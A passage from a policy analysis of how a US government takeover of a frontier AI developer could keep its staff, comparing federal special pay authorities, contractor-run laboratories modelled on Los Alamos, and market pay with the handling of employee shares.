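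The published version of *Financial Incentives as Signals* reports that 36% more people applied when the job sounded more lucrative. According to the thesis version, *Essays in Development Economics* (2015), candidates who had volunteered in health care before were 36% less likely to apply when the advert promised high earnings, while those who had never volunteered were three times as likely to. When the researchers invited the new recruits to give money privately to a health charity, those from the high-pay villages gave 55% less. Over two years, 27% of all recruits dropped out, and the rate was 14 percentage points higher in the high-pay villages than in the low-pay ones.

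Some recruits must have quit out of disappointment, since most of those who expected the top earnings did not get them. Deserranno finds that differences in recruits' social motivation account for about 40% of the gap.

The two results probably differ because the applicants in Uganda knew less about the job. Neither BRAC nor the job had existed in their villages before, so candidates used the pay to guess what the work was about. In a separate survey, people who heard the high figure were 17% more likely to see the job as a way to earn money than as a way to improve health. Deserranno expects no such effect where people already know the job and the employer. The Mexican posts were ordinary salaried government jobs, which applicants would probably have recognised as public service at either wage.

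AI researchers know what a frontier lab does, so they would learn little about the work from high pay. They might learn more from the pay at a new public agency whose purpose was still unclear, and in that case the Ugandan result gives Schneier and Sanders some support. If such an agency advertised modest salaries, it might well attract people who believed in it. But the Mexican evidence suggests it would also miss some of the most able candidates, because they are the ones with good offers elsewhere.

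A takeover is harder because the government inherits a workforce the company has already recruited. Neither experiment cut the pay of existing staff, but the Ugandan recruits earned less than they had expected, which is similar to a mild pay cut. Those who had previously volunteered in health care were 13 percentage points less likely to quit. By analogy, staff who joined a developer for its mission should be the most likely to accept civil service pay. Some of Anthropic's early employees may fit that description, and many of them can now afford to work for $197,200 a year. But most of the company's staff joined in the past two years, when it was offering some of the highest pay in the world, and as a group they seem more like the recruits from the high-pay villages.

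## The case for special pay authorities inside government

Congress wrote the federal pay caps and can make exceptions to them. Supporters of special pay authorities would use such exceptions to bring a developer's staff into government, where they would work under federal ethics law and answer to an agency head whom Congress can question, rather than to a contractor. Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), has made a similar argument for hiring AI specialists directly. In remarks OPM published, he pointed to the government's "very heavy reliance on contractors and consultants" and said he wanted the talent to stay in government long term.

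Some existing exceptions speed up hiring, others raise pay, and a few do both. The Defense Department can appoint "highly qualified experts" without following civil service hiring rules, but the U.S. Code's *Attracting highly qualified experts* caps their salaries at the normal maximum for senior-level posts, $228,000 in 2026. Critical position pay, the main exception open to agencies across the government, raises the salary for a post but leaves the hiring process unchanged.

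A government that took over a developer would mostly need the power to pay more, because the staff would already be there. It would still need a legal way to appoint several thousand people at once, since agencies normally advertise posts and compare applicants before hiring.

### The main authorities

| Authority | Highest salary at 2026 rates | Limit on posts | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical position pay (5 U.S.C. 5377) | $253,100, or more with approval from OPM's director | 800 across the government | Most agencies |
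| Defence experts in science and engineering (10 U.S.C. 4092) | $438,450 at DARPA and four other bodies; generally $228,000 elsewhere | 140 at DARPA, 327 in total | Defense Department |
| Title 42 (42 U.S.C. 209) | No figure in the statute | None | Mainly the health department |
| Financial regulators' own scales | Above $300,000 at several of them | None | Bank and securities regulators |
| Cybersecurity Talent Management System (6 U.S.C. 658) | $292,300, or $379,650 in exceptional cases | None | Homeland Security Department |

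To use critical position pay, an agency must show that a post needs extremely high expertise, that an important mission depends on it, and that other incentives have not worked or would not work. OPM's *Critical Position Pay* states that the recipient gets no locality pay. The salary also counts toward the aggregate pay limit, so someone earning $400,000 would have no room under it for a bonus.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, has the highest fixed pay ceiling. The U.S. Code's *Personnel management authority to attract experts*, as amended in December 2024, lets DARPA pay up to 150% of the Vice President's salary in any of its 140 special posts. Before that amendment, only five of those posts could pay more than the Vice President earns, so Congress has been willing to loosen this limit. Appointments last up to four years and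 can be extended by two. The same law gave the Pentagon's AI office five special posts, capped at the Vice President's salary, but that authority expired at the end of 2024.

Title 42 of the US Code, which covers public health, lets the health department hire scientists as "special consultants" or research fellows outside the civil service rules. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's infectious disease institute, earned $434,312 in 2020, more than the president's $400,000.

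Financial regulators have the widest exemption from the General Schedule. Congress exempted the main banking regulators in 1989 and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2002. Each regulator sets its own pay scale, but the law requires them to keep their pay comparable to avoid outbidding one another. The scales cover the whole staff, which makes them the closest model for a developer that would bring 5,000 employees into government. They are less useful for deciding how much to pay, because a bank examiner's outside offers are far lower than a frontier researcher's.

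### How agencies have used them

Agencies have rarely used critical position pay. According to OPM, 15 agencies had permission to use it for 65 posts in 2025, but only 25 people received it.

OPM blamed some of this on its own rules, which allowed salaries up to level I only in "exceptional circumstances" and higher salaries only in "rare circumstances" with the president's written approval. The rules defined neither term. On 26 August 2026, a new rule removed both tests and gave OPM's director the final decision on higher salaries. In a memorandum to agencies, *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*, Kupor (2026) urged them to make full use of the authority.

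President Trump had already approved salaries of up to $400,000 for 400 posts in May. *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (Kupor, 2026) describes this as the first time any administration had sought and won approval to pay above level I. The posts are for investment, engineering, financial and legal specialists who will work on deals in areas such as critical minerals, so they are little help to an AI agency. They also take up half of the government's 800 special-pay posts, and agencies already had 65, so about 335 remain. If an AI agency got all of them, it could fill posts equal to roughly 6% of Anthropic's staff.

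Critical position pay is also insecure for the employee. An agency can reduce or end it, and under the new rule the employee cannot appeal. A General Schedule engineer on $400,000 could drop back to $197,200. Agencies can ask for a service agreement, but it does little to keep staff from leaving, because someone who leaves early keeps all the critical pay already received.

The Internal Revenue Service has a separate special pay authority, which the U.S. Code's *Pay authority for critical positions* caps at the Vice President's salary. Congress let a related authority for up to 40 hires there lapse in 2013 and did not revive it until 2019. A researcher considering a government job offer might reasonably worry about a similar lapse.

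### The cybersecurity system

The Homeland Security Department's Cybersecurity Talent Management System was a much more ambitious attempt. Congress authorised it in 2014, and the department spent seven years designing it before launching it in November 2021. The system speeds up hiring and raises pay. Its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations replace nearly all other federal law on how the department appoints, classifies and pays the staff in the system. The *Salary limitations* section lists five salary ceilings, the highest equal to the Vice President's pay. A separate range for exceptional cases reaches 150% of level I of the Executive Schedule, the federal pay scale for senior officials.

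The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) hoped to make 150 job offers by the end of September 2022. It had made about four hires by late August, according to Nextgov's *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent* (2022). Nextgov's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023) reported that the total had reached only 80 by the following April.

By mid-2024, the department had made 345 offers and employed 189 people through the system. ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program* reports that the first hire took six months. Hysen, the department's chief information officer, conceded that it had taken too long to set up the system and start hiring. He still told a House committee that the department was trying to "aggressively expand" it, according to Federal News Network.

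The department's inspector general later found that the system had produced several hundred hires, short of the estimated 2,000. According to FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*, the inspector general attributed the department's wider trouble hiring cybersecurity and AI staff to inconsistent practices between its agencies, complex security clearances, and pay that was still below the private sector's.

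It is hard to tell how much the higher pay helped, because so much else went wrong. But a similar delay would by itself be a serious problem in a takeover. Staff at a developer would have other offers within days, so Congress would have to set their pay in the takeover law rather than ask an agency to design a new system afterwards.

In the same department, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran a separate bonus scheme that paid more than $138 million in retention incentives between 2020 and 2024. The Record reports that auditors found people without critical cybersecurity skills receiving $21,000 to $25,000 a year. The auditors could not account for all the money because the agency had not kept proper records of who received it. Special pay is easier to defend when it goes only to people who would otherwise leave, and the agency could not show that its incentives did.

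### What auditors found about Title 42

Title 42 shows that a special pay authority can cover thousands of scientists. A 2012 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the health department had 6,697 Title 42 employees in 2010, 25% more than in 2006. At the National Institutes of Health, the main federal medical research agency, they made up a quarter of all staff and 44% of researchers and clinicians.

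Only 1,461 of the 6,697 earned more than the General Schedule's cap, which is level IV of the Executive Schedule and was $155,500 at the time. The other 78% had salaries within the cap, so the department probably made most of these appointments to hire more quickly and flexibly, or to set pay without the grades and steps, rather than to pay above the cap.

GAO criticized the department's oversight of Title 42. Department policy allowed these appointments only after other methods had failed to find a qualified candidate, but GAO found few cases in which officials had documented this. The department also had no reliable data on its use of the authority because its personnel records were inconsistent. It tightened part of its policy around the time of the review. These are real failings, but they concern paperwork more than results, and GAO did not conclude that the department should stop using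 Title 42. The bigger difficulty in applying the model to AI is that AI companies can offer researchers millions of dollars in shares, while the universities and hospitals that are medical researchers' main alternatives do not.

### The US Tech Force

The newest federal recruitment drive, the US Tech Force, relies on ordinary federal pay. OPM launched it in December 2025 to bring early-career engineers into agencies for two years. Salaries run from about $150,000 to $200,000, and most posts are at grades 13 and 14 of the General Schedule, according to Fortune (2025). More than two dozen companies, including Microsoft, Meta and xAI, agreed to provide training and to consider participants for jobs afterwards. Some also planned to lend experienced managers.

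The first Tech Force cohort was supposed to have 1,000 people. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that OPM had hired about 200 people by May, but only ten had started work. About 60 had started by June, and about 500 by mid-November. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained about how long agencies took to bring in people whom OPM had already found. Pete Waterman, who runs a federal programme for approving cloud software, wrote in a post that the legal preference for military veterans had made hiring harder. He was temporarily put on administrative leave because of the post.

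The programme's design may cause some of the delay. LawAI's *US Tech Force* compares two earlier programmes for early-career staff. In the small US Digital Corps, one agency employed all the staff and lent them to other agencies. In the larger Presidential Management Fellows programme, OPM picked the finalists but agencies made the final hiring decisions. The Tech Force resembles the Fellows programme, because OPM offers candidates to agencies that each have their own procedures.

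Still, 500 recruits in 11 months is far more than the cybersecurity system hired in its first two and a half years, even though the programme has lower pay ceilings. For junior staff, a well-known programme with strong political backing may matter more than a high maximum salary. The Pentagon has since opened its own track, "War Force" (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent*). The original programme had much less early success in borrowing people from companies, and by June Kupor could point to only one technologist who had come directly from a partner.

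Company shares were an obstacle to borrowing staff this way. Section 209, which bans outside pay, might have forced recruits to give up or restructure their unvested stock, according to Nextgov's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). OPM considered this an "existential challenge" for the Tech Force and asked the Justice Department whether the shares of people on unpaid leave from a company could keep vesting.

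The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded that employees on leave from a company to work in government can generally keep vesting in its shares. Section 209 applies only if there is an intentional, direct link between the outside pay and the government work. The department saw no such link where the company had granted the shares earlier, on its standard terms, and required only that the employee stay employed there. The company should also offer similar leave for other reasons, and should make any discretionary share awards before it starts choosing whom to nominate. Granting new shares during government service could break the law.

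This would do little for the staff of a government-controlled AI developer. The opinion assumes that participants stay out of all matters affecting their company to avoid breaking section 208, the conflict-of-interest law. An engineer on leave from Microsoft can rebuild a benefits website without touching Microsoft's contracts, but a researcher whose agency now builds her old company's models has nothing else to work on. The department also had in mind a large listed company with a diversified business, and it declined to consider start-ups. OpenAI is still private, and Anthropic, though now listed, earns nearly all its money from its models.

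The opinion has limits even for government bodies that only test models. A researcher on leave from Anthropic could not evaluate Anthropic's models. She might also have to avoid evaluating OpenAI's, since a bad result for a rival could raise the value of her Anthropic shares.

### Recruitment at the government AI institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models for security risks. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department laboratory that has its own pay bands, though salaries in those bands stop at the same level IV cap as the General Schedule. In April 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, the center hired Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano had led a research team at OpenAI and was one of the best-known people in the field, but he had left OpenAI three years earlier to found a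 nonprofit, so he was not giving up a frontier developer's salary to join.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which does similar work on a larger scale, pays more than the normal civil service rate. Its 2025 job adverts offered packages from £65,000 to £145,000. The top package combined an ordinary civil service salary of £68,770 with a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. The allowance keeps the institute's staff on the standard grades while paying some of them more than double the standard salary. The maximum was just below £150,000, the level at which the Treasury then had to approve civil servants' pay.

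The institute has attracted senior people from the companies on these terms. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. By May 2024, less than a year after the government set it up, it had more than 30 technical researchers. The institute's top pay package is about 6% of the £2.3 million that OpenAI's British subsidiary spent per employee in 2025. Pay at the companies was lower when most of the institute's senior hires joined, but the gap was already large.

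### Whether special pay could keep a developer's staff

Even DARPA's maximum salary, $438,450, is far below frontier pay. It is more than the salary of the researcher in the earlier example, but she would lose her $1 million a year in shares, so her total pay would fall by 69%, compared with 82% on civil service pay. The extra $190,000 or so a year would probably matter to her, but a rival could still offer her three times as much as DARPA's maximum.

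Special pay would do more for staff whose market pay is lower, such as those in finance, security or operations. Some of them might lose little or nothing in yearly pay. The cost would also be manageable, since paying all 5,300 Anthropic employees DARPA's maximum would take about $2.3 billion a year, roughly a third of what the company spends on them now. The number of posts is a harder limit. DARPA and the other defence bodies have 327 between them, so Congress would have to pass something closer to the financial regulators' exemption, with a much higher pay ceiling.

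Supporters can reply that the AI institutes recruited from the companies anyway, which is good evidence that some excellent researchers will accept a very large pay cut for work they consider important. An institute also offers work that a company cannot, such as testing several developers' unreleased models. And many people treat a government job as a few years' work, after which they can return to a company with better contacts and lose little in earnings over a whole career.

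But an institute needs only a few dozen such people and can search the whole industry for them. Suppose that 2% of frontier staff would take a 70% pay cut to work for the government. Anthropic and OpenAI together employ at least 9,000 people, so about 180 would be willing, enough to staff several good evaluation teams. If the government instead took over Anthropic and cut everyone's pay by 70%, and only 2% of staff stayed, the company would keep 106 of its 5,300 employees.

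The true share is unknown, but it would almost certainly be higher among people who could keep their job and colleagues than among people who had to move. Even at 50%, the developer would lose more than 2,600 people, many of them to its direct competitors, while an institute with the same pay scale would have far more applicants than posts.

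## The case for a laboratory run by a contractor

Schneier and Sanders model their proposal on the national laboratories but want civil service pay, which most of the laboratories do not use. Staff there generally work for a management and operating contractor, which pays them on its own scales. Supporters of the contractor model would run an AI developer the same way. The state would own the data centres and model weights and decide what to build, and the contractor would employ the researchers.

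Under this arrangement, officials can direct the work without bringing staff under federal hiring rules, the General Schedule or the aggregate pay limit. Sections 208 and 209, the criminal laws on conflicts of interest and outside pay, cover federal employees, so they would not apply either. The researcher in the earlier example could keep her vested shares, and a foundation could legally top up her salary. She would still profit from judging her old company's model safe to release, so the contract would need its own conflict rules, which could bar her from release decisions but let her do the research.

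Contractor-run laboratories also have a long record of secret and dangerous work. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have designed and engineered American nuclear weapons for more than 70 years. Los Alamos and Sandia each have about 16,000 staff, three times as many as Anthropic, so a developer's size should not be an obstacle.

### Los Alamos and the Bell Report

The University of California agreed to run Los Alamos in 1943 as a wartime service. Its president, Robert Sproul, intended the university's part in secret weapons research to end with the war, according to Pelfrey (2018). Instead, the university ran the laboratory alone until 2006, and it still belongs to Triad National Security, the group that holds the contract today. AIP, a federation of physics societies, describes Triad as a nonprofit partnership of the university, Texas A&M and the research institute Battelle.

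The main reason for using a university was probably that it let the scientists remain civilians. The army had first planned to make them officers, and some of the physicists it most wanted objected. The university contract also let many of the scientists keep roughly the pay they were used to. The laboratory set some salaries by a scientist's degree and the years since he had earned it. For other recruits it matched their previous pay, on a principle of "no loss, no gain". Academics received twelve-tenths of their old salary, because universities normally paid them for ten months of the year.

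This soon caused resentment, because recruits from industry earned more than academics, and technicians hired at market rates often earned more than the younger scientists who outranked them. The government had a veto over pay even in this first contractor-run weapons laboratory. The laboratory proposed a common pay scale in June 1943, but the army did not approve it until February 1944, and in the meantime there was no system for promoting anyone.

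"No loss, no gain" would appeal to an AI developer's staff, but it would be very expensive and cause the same resentments. The example researcher would receive $1.4 million a year. A colleague in the same job who joined on a different date, with a larger or smaller share grant, might receive half or double that.

Contracting grew after the war. Federal research spending rose from about $100 million a year in the late 1930s to more than $10 billion in 1962, and outside institutions did over 80% of the work. Critics said that agencies were using contracts to get around civil service rules. President Kennedy asked his budget director, David Bell, to look into it with the heads of the main agencies. Their report, the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), is usually called the Bell Report. Kennedy approved it and sent it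 to Congress, according to his *Letter to the President of the Senate* (1962).

Bell and his colleagues wanted contracting to continue. They thought a contractor-run facility let the government keep most of the control it would have over its own laboratory, while allowing more freedom over staffing. They proposed that the government repay contractors only for salaries comparable with those for similar private work. Any salary above about $25,000 a year (roughly $270,000 in today's money) would need a senior official's personal approval.

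But the Bell Report also described the harm that contracting had done inside government. Contractors offered better salaries and facilities than federal agencies, and often more interesting work. Many officials in charge of major programmes earned much less than the people who carried out minor parts of them. For at least ten years, the government had failed to attract its share of the best new mathematics and physics PhDs. Contracting had also let agencies avoid fixing their own problems. Bell's group wanted Congress to raise federal salaries, and opposed arbitrary limits on contractors' pay.

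Congress wrote the principle of comparable pay into law later in 1962, but the Congressional Budget Office's comparison for 2022 showed that federal pay for highly educated staff had still not fully caught up.

### How the Energy Department controls contractor pay

The Department of Energy's rule for these contracts, *970.3102-506 Compensation for personal services*, generally lets the contractor, rather than the government, set each scientist's pay within pay policies and total budgets that the department has approved. Each contract also sets a threshold above which an official must approve a person's pay.

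The contracting officer manages the contract for the government. Under the Department of Energy's August order, *Contractor Human Resource Management Programs* (2026), this officer approves the initial design of the pay system. The officer must also approve the pay of the laboratory's director and other key people before the government will reimburse it.

Contractors also propose a budget for raises each year and justify it with market surveys. In *Approval Procedures for Fiscal Year (FY) 2025*, Gonzalez (2024) told the department's officials to expect increases of about 3.8%. Contractors may aim to pay above the market median for jobs they classify as critical skills.

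According to the same memo, managers may consider resignations and rejected job offers when deciding what a laboratory needs, but federal purchasing rules do not count either as evidence that higher pay is reasonable. Even if a third of an AI laboratory's researchers resigned, the contractor would still have to justify higher pay with survey data from similar employers.

Such data would be easy to find for AI and would support very high pay, but much of that pay comes in shares. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, does not let the government reimburse pay whose value depends on changes in a share price. The contractor could replace shares with cash at the government's expense, but only up to the reimbursement cap.

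### The reimbursement cap and its exception

Congress set the current cap at $487,000 in 2013. It applies to contracts awarded since 24 June 2014 and replaced an older formula, according to the Federal Register (2016). The cap rises each year with the cost of employing American workers. It was $671,000 for 2025 (White House, *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014*, 2024). Shire and Buchanan (2026) apply the same formula in *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026* to get $695,000 for 2026.

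The older formula still applies to contracts awarded before that date, according to the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Determination of the Statutory Formula Benchmark Compensation Amount* (2016). This could matter at Livermore, whose contract dates from 2007. A new AI laboratory would have a new contract, so the $695,000 cap would apply.

The cap covers salary, bonuses, deferred pay and some benefits. As Shire and Buchanan stress, the government does not automatically reimburse the contractor for all pay below the cap, since pay must also be reasonable for the job.

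The law lets an agency head approve "narrowly targeted exceptions" to the cap for scientists, engineers and other specialists if the agency needs them to keep access to critical skills. The Energy Department could therefore reimburse the contractor for an AI researcher's full market salary without a new act of Congress. It is unclear whether any agency has ever used this power. An exception might cover a few hundred leading researchers, but one that covered most of a developer's 5,300 employees would be hard to justify as narrowly targeted.

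### What the laboratories pay

Ordinary laboratory pay is far below the cap. The average salary at Sandia was $145,000 in 2025, according to Sandia Lab News. Sandia spent nearly $2.95 billion on labour for about 16,000 people, or roughly $184,000 each, about a seventh of what Anthropic spends per employee. Los Alamos National Laboratory paid 16,487 workers a total of $2.04 billion in fiscal 2025, an average of about $124,000.

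Both averages are well below $197,200, the maximum General Schedule salary. They include technicians and office staff, so senior scientists must earn considerably more. Although the laboratories are exempt from the federal pay scales, their typical employee is not highly paid by the standards of the AI industry.

Directors do much better. Oswald (2014), in *LANL chief's compensation tops $1.5M*, found that the annual compensation of the Los Alamos director, Charles McMillan, had passed $1.5 million, about seven times the energy secretary's salary. The director's compensation had been $800,348 in 2009, and by 2014 it was nearly three times what it was in 2006, the last year the university ran the laboratory alone. By 2014 the operator was a private consortium that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel. The choice of contractor therefore seems to affect directors' pay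 a good deal, even when the site and mission stay the same.

Bonuses for everyone else are small. The Department of Energy's *Modification No. P00195* (2025), a change to the Los Alamos contract, sets these limits:

- **Retention pay** of up to 2.5% of the previous year's total base salaries, for staff with critical or scarce skills.
- **Incentive pay** of up to 3% of the same total, raised from 2%.
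- **A hiring bonus** of up to 20% of base pay or $25,000, whichever is less.

Los Alamos can spend about $51 million a year on retention, or roughly $3,100 per worker. It concentrates the money on particular groups, such as the specialists who prevent accidental nuclear chain reactions.

An AI laboratory could do the same. If it had 5,300 staff on an average salary of $400,000, the 2.5% limit would give it $53 million a year for retention. Split evenly, that would be $10,000 each, which would hardly influence anyone. The laboratory could instead give 180 people $295,000 each, enough to raise a $400,000 salary to the cap. These percentages are contract terms, so the department could agree to higher ones without asking Congress.

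The laboratories do not appear to publish turnover or salaries for AI specialists, so it is unclear how many they lose to companies at current pay. The stability of their workforce as a whole is weak evidence that they retain AI staff, because a nuclear weapons designer has almost nowhere else in the country to do that work, while an AI researcher at Los Alamos can apply to a dozen companies.

### The example researcher's pay

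If the contractor paid the example researcher the full $695,000, her cash pay would rise by nearly three-quarters. She would still lose $1 million a year in shares, valued at the grant price, so her total pay would fall by half, a much smaller cut than she would take in any federal post.

| Arrangement | Her yearly pay | Change |
|---|---|---|
| At the company | $1.4 million | |
| Contractor-run laboratory, at the reimbursement cap | $695,000 | −50% |
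| DARPA's highest salary | $438,450 | −69% |
| Top scientific post in the civil service | $292,300 | −79% |
| Top of the General Schedule, with a 25% retention incentive | $246,500 | −82% |

She would also have a better chance of keeping her $4 million in unvested shares. If the company survived outside the laboratory, it could let the shares keep vesting without exposing her to prosecution under section 208, though the contract might forbid this. If the company refused, the contractor could not easily replace the shares. The cap is $295,000 a year above her old salary, so the contractor would need more than 13 years to pay her an extra $4 million.

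### Who would pay above the cap

To match the researcher's current pay, the contractor would have to add $705,000 a year of its own money. Most laboratory contractors have little money of their own. Their main income beyond repaid costs is a management fee, which at the weapons laboratories is tens of millions of dollars a year. A fee of $50 million would cover the difference for about 70 such researchers and leave nothing for the contractor's owners.

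The sums are far larger for a whole developer. Anthropic's average cost per employee is about $1.28 million, which is $585,000 above the cap. For 5,300 people, the contractor would have to cover at least $3.1 billion a year above the cap.

The existing laboratories have almost no customers besides the federal government who could help fund them. The federal government funded 98% of research spending at Livermore in fiscal 2025 and about 99% at Los Alamos and Sandia, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*. Businesses paid for about $46 million of the $4.1 billion spent on research at Los Alamos.

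An AI contractor might have many other customers. If Anthropic ran the laboratory under contract and went on selling its models, it could pay staff from those sales and keep granting them shares. This arrangement would probably keep the most staff, but it would give the government the least control. The employees' largest rewards would depend on commercial success, and managers would have to choose between commercial customers and the public mission whenever computing power was short. The Bell Report warned about a similar conflict, in which a company advises the government on a weapons system and then seeks the contract to build it.

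A commercial business could also complicate the contract. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, agencies must justify many contracts that do not have a fixed price. The FAR Council, which coordinates federal purchasing rules, exempts research and development contracts. A laboratory that trained new models would presumably qualify for the exemption, but one that mostly served existing models to customers might not.

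### Hidden pay and weak oversight

Critics can fairly say that this model hides high public pay. Anyone can look up what a grade 15 engineer earns, but no equivalent table exists for a contractor's staff, even when taxpayers fund almost all of their salaries. In 2014, Oswald found the Los Alamos director's compensation in federal records but nothing similar for Sandia. Federal law requires many contractors that depend on public money to disclose the pay of their five highest-paid executives, but the highest-paid people at an AI laboratory might be researchers, whom that rule would not cover.

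Supporters can answer that officials approve the pay system and that Congress can demand the figures. These checks give some protection against waste, but they do not show the public what it is paying for. The government could address much of this objection by publishing the number of employees in each pay band, without naming them.

Oversight is a harder problem. Bell and his colleagues insisted that full-time officials make the main decisions about government research and be competent to judge the results. At an AI laboratory, an official earning at most $197,200 might have to decide whether a model is safe to release, on the advice of researchers earning $695,000. The contractor could also hire away the best officials, as contractors were doing in 1962. The government would therefore still have to recruit its own AI specialists, perhaps a few hundred instead of several thousand, and probably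 pay them under a special authority.

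## The case for keeping company pay at market rates

A contractor-run laboratory would halve the example researcher's pay even if it paid her at the reimbursement cap. Keeping her on the company's payroll at market rates would avoid that cut. Supporters concede that this is expensive but think losing the staff would cost more.

### Why the staff are hard to replace

Nobody has a reliable method for training a frontier model. jhallard describes experiments that work for reasons no one can explain, and training runs that need careful analysis to find out why they fell short. Staff remember much of what they learn from this work without writing it down, and no government can seize a researcher's memory of which settings failed. A finished model keeps running after its builders resign, so losing staff would matter most for unfinished models, which may need the few people who understand their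 quirks.

Rivals could hire those people within days, because California voids almost all non-compete agreements. Trade-secret law stops a researcher from taking files, and she could face prosecution for describing research the state had classified, but the rival would still get her skill and judgement. British courts enforce reasonable non-competes, which might slow departures from a British developer by some months. Congress could override California's rule, but a researcher waiting out a year-long non-compete is no more use to the state than one who has joined a rival.

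The work could suffer before anyone resigned. In jhallard's imagined takeover, staff stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, and work on a modified model takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important people then leave within a month, and the reorganisation distracts everyone else. This is one former insider's thought experiment, but turnover figures would not show the slowdown it describes.

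Several critics of state control made similar predictions in 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* (2026) warns that top talent "might well flee" to countries where it can still pursue innovation and profit. The Cairo Review makes the same point about China, where a nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects instead that state control would stifle competition and threaten free speech, and does not predict that staff would leave.

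None of these critics offers data on departures, and moves abroad seem less likely than moves within the US. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the executive branch could use export controls to stop a whole company from relocating. Individuals could still emigrate, but most would find it easier to join an American rival. That would change if the government took over every American frontier developer at once.

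Money also has limits as a way to hold a team together. Meta's huge offers in 2025 attracted well-known researchers, but in early 2026 jhallard still ranked Meta behind the leading American labs. This supports preserving a team that already works, though it suggests that pay alone may not be enough to preserve it. Frontier developers also employ many people on visas, and if the government required security clearances, some of them would have to give up their work whatever the company paid.

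### What a takeover does to employees' shares

Market pay at a frontier developer consists largely of shares, so a promise to leave pay unchanged means little until the state decides what happens to the shares.

The simplest arrangement is for the shares to keep trading, with the state as one shareholder. If the state buys its stake from existing investors, staff own the same fraction of the company as before. If the company instead issues new shares to the state, as it might under Senator Sanders's bill, doubling the number of shares should roughly halve the price. Anthropic could compensate staff for the loss on their unvested stock units by granting about a billion more units, at the expense of all shareholders, including the public.

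The share price would also depend on what investors expected the state to do. If officials delayed a profitable model for safety reasons, the shares would probably fall, and the staff who carried out the delay would lose money on theirs. The company could compensate them with larger grants, but the state would then be paying staff to put up with its own policy.

Anthropic's staff also have a say in how the company is run. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a special class of stock for employees other than the founders, with votes on certain limited matters and no economic rights. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust that appoints most of the directors. A state that took control would probably want to remove that power. Leaving staff some vote on lesser matters would cost no money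 and might matter to people who joined because of how the company governs itself.

A full buyout treats owners well but is bad for retention, because every vested option would turn into cash on the day of the sale. At the listing price, Anthropic's staff held options worth about $142 billion after the cost of exercising them. If all the options had vested, which is unlikely, that would be about $27 million per employee, enough for people to leave whenever they like.

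The buyer then has to decide what to do with the unvested awards. Cancelling them would save money but anger staff and give them a reason to leave. Paying them out immediately would be generous but would remove a reason to stay. Company buyers often convert unvested awards into cash paid on the original vesting dates, and a state that wanted to keep the staff would probably do the same. For Anthropic's stock units, this would cost about $85 billion at the listing price, a small part of a purchase worth well over $1 trillion.

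The shares could also lose most of their value, perhaps because investors expected the state to run the company at a loss. The example researcher would then forfeit very little by leaving, and a rival could compensate her cheaply. Early Anthropic staff would be better protected than recent hires because the early options cost an average of $2.91 a share to exercise. Those options would still be worth something if the share price fell by 90%, from $83 to $8.30.

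| What happens | Her 50,000 vested shares | Her 50,000 unvested shares | What she forfeits by resigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading continues at $80 | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| New shares for the state halve the price to $40 | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| The state buys her out at $80 and keeps the old schedule | $4 million in cash | $4 million in cash over two years | $4 million |
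| The state buys her out at $80 and pays everything at once | $4 million in cash | $4 million in cash | Nothing |
| The price falls to $8 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

The award needed to keep staff would depend on why share prices collapsed as well as how far they fell. If only the state-controlled developer's shares fell, rivals could still offer valuable stock, and the state would have to replace almost everything its staff had lost. In the industry-wide crash that Schneier and Sanders have in mind, a much smaller award might be enough.

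The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property, which courts usually measure by fair market value. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) cites the law professor Ilya Somin's view that shares are plainly property, and that the government would still owe compensation if it seized half of them and called it a tax. The amount could be very large, as the Washington Examiner put half the equity of the seven largest AI companies at about $2.5 trillion in June 2026, before Anthropic listed.

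Employees who own shares would have the same claim to compensation as any other investor, but unvested awards are harder to claim for because the company can usually dismiss employees before their awards vest. An employee might argue that the promise of shares is itself property, since courts protect some contract rights. But in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's output, and a customer who had contracted to buy some of it received no compensation. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it. A court could see unvested shares in a nationalized company the same way. Award agreements also tend to give the board wide discretion when a company changes hands. The takeover law would need to protect these awards explicitly, because staff could not count on a court to do so.

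### Ways to replace lost shares

The state could offer the researcher a cash retention award of $4 million if she stays for two years. She would know exactly how much she would receive, and the company would not need a share price. But the incentive would end on the day the award was paid, so people with the same payment date might all leave in the same month. Staggered payments would reduce this risk. A large cash award is also easy for politicians to attack before it is paid, as happened with AIG's retention contracts in 2009. Putting the money in a trust at the outset would protect it better than a promise would, but it would also attract attention sooner.

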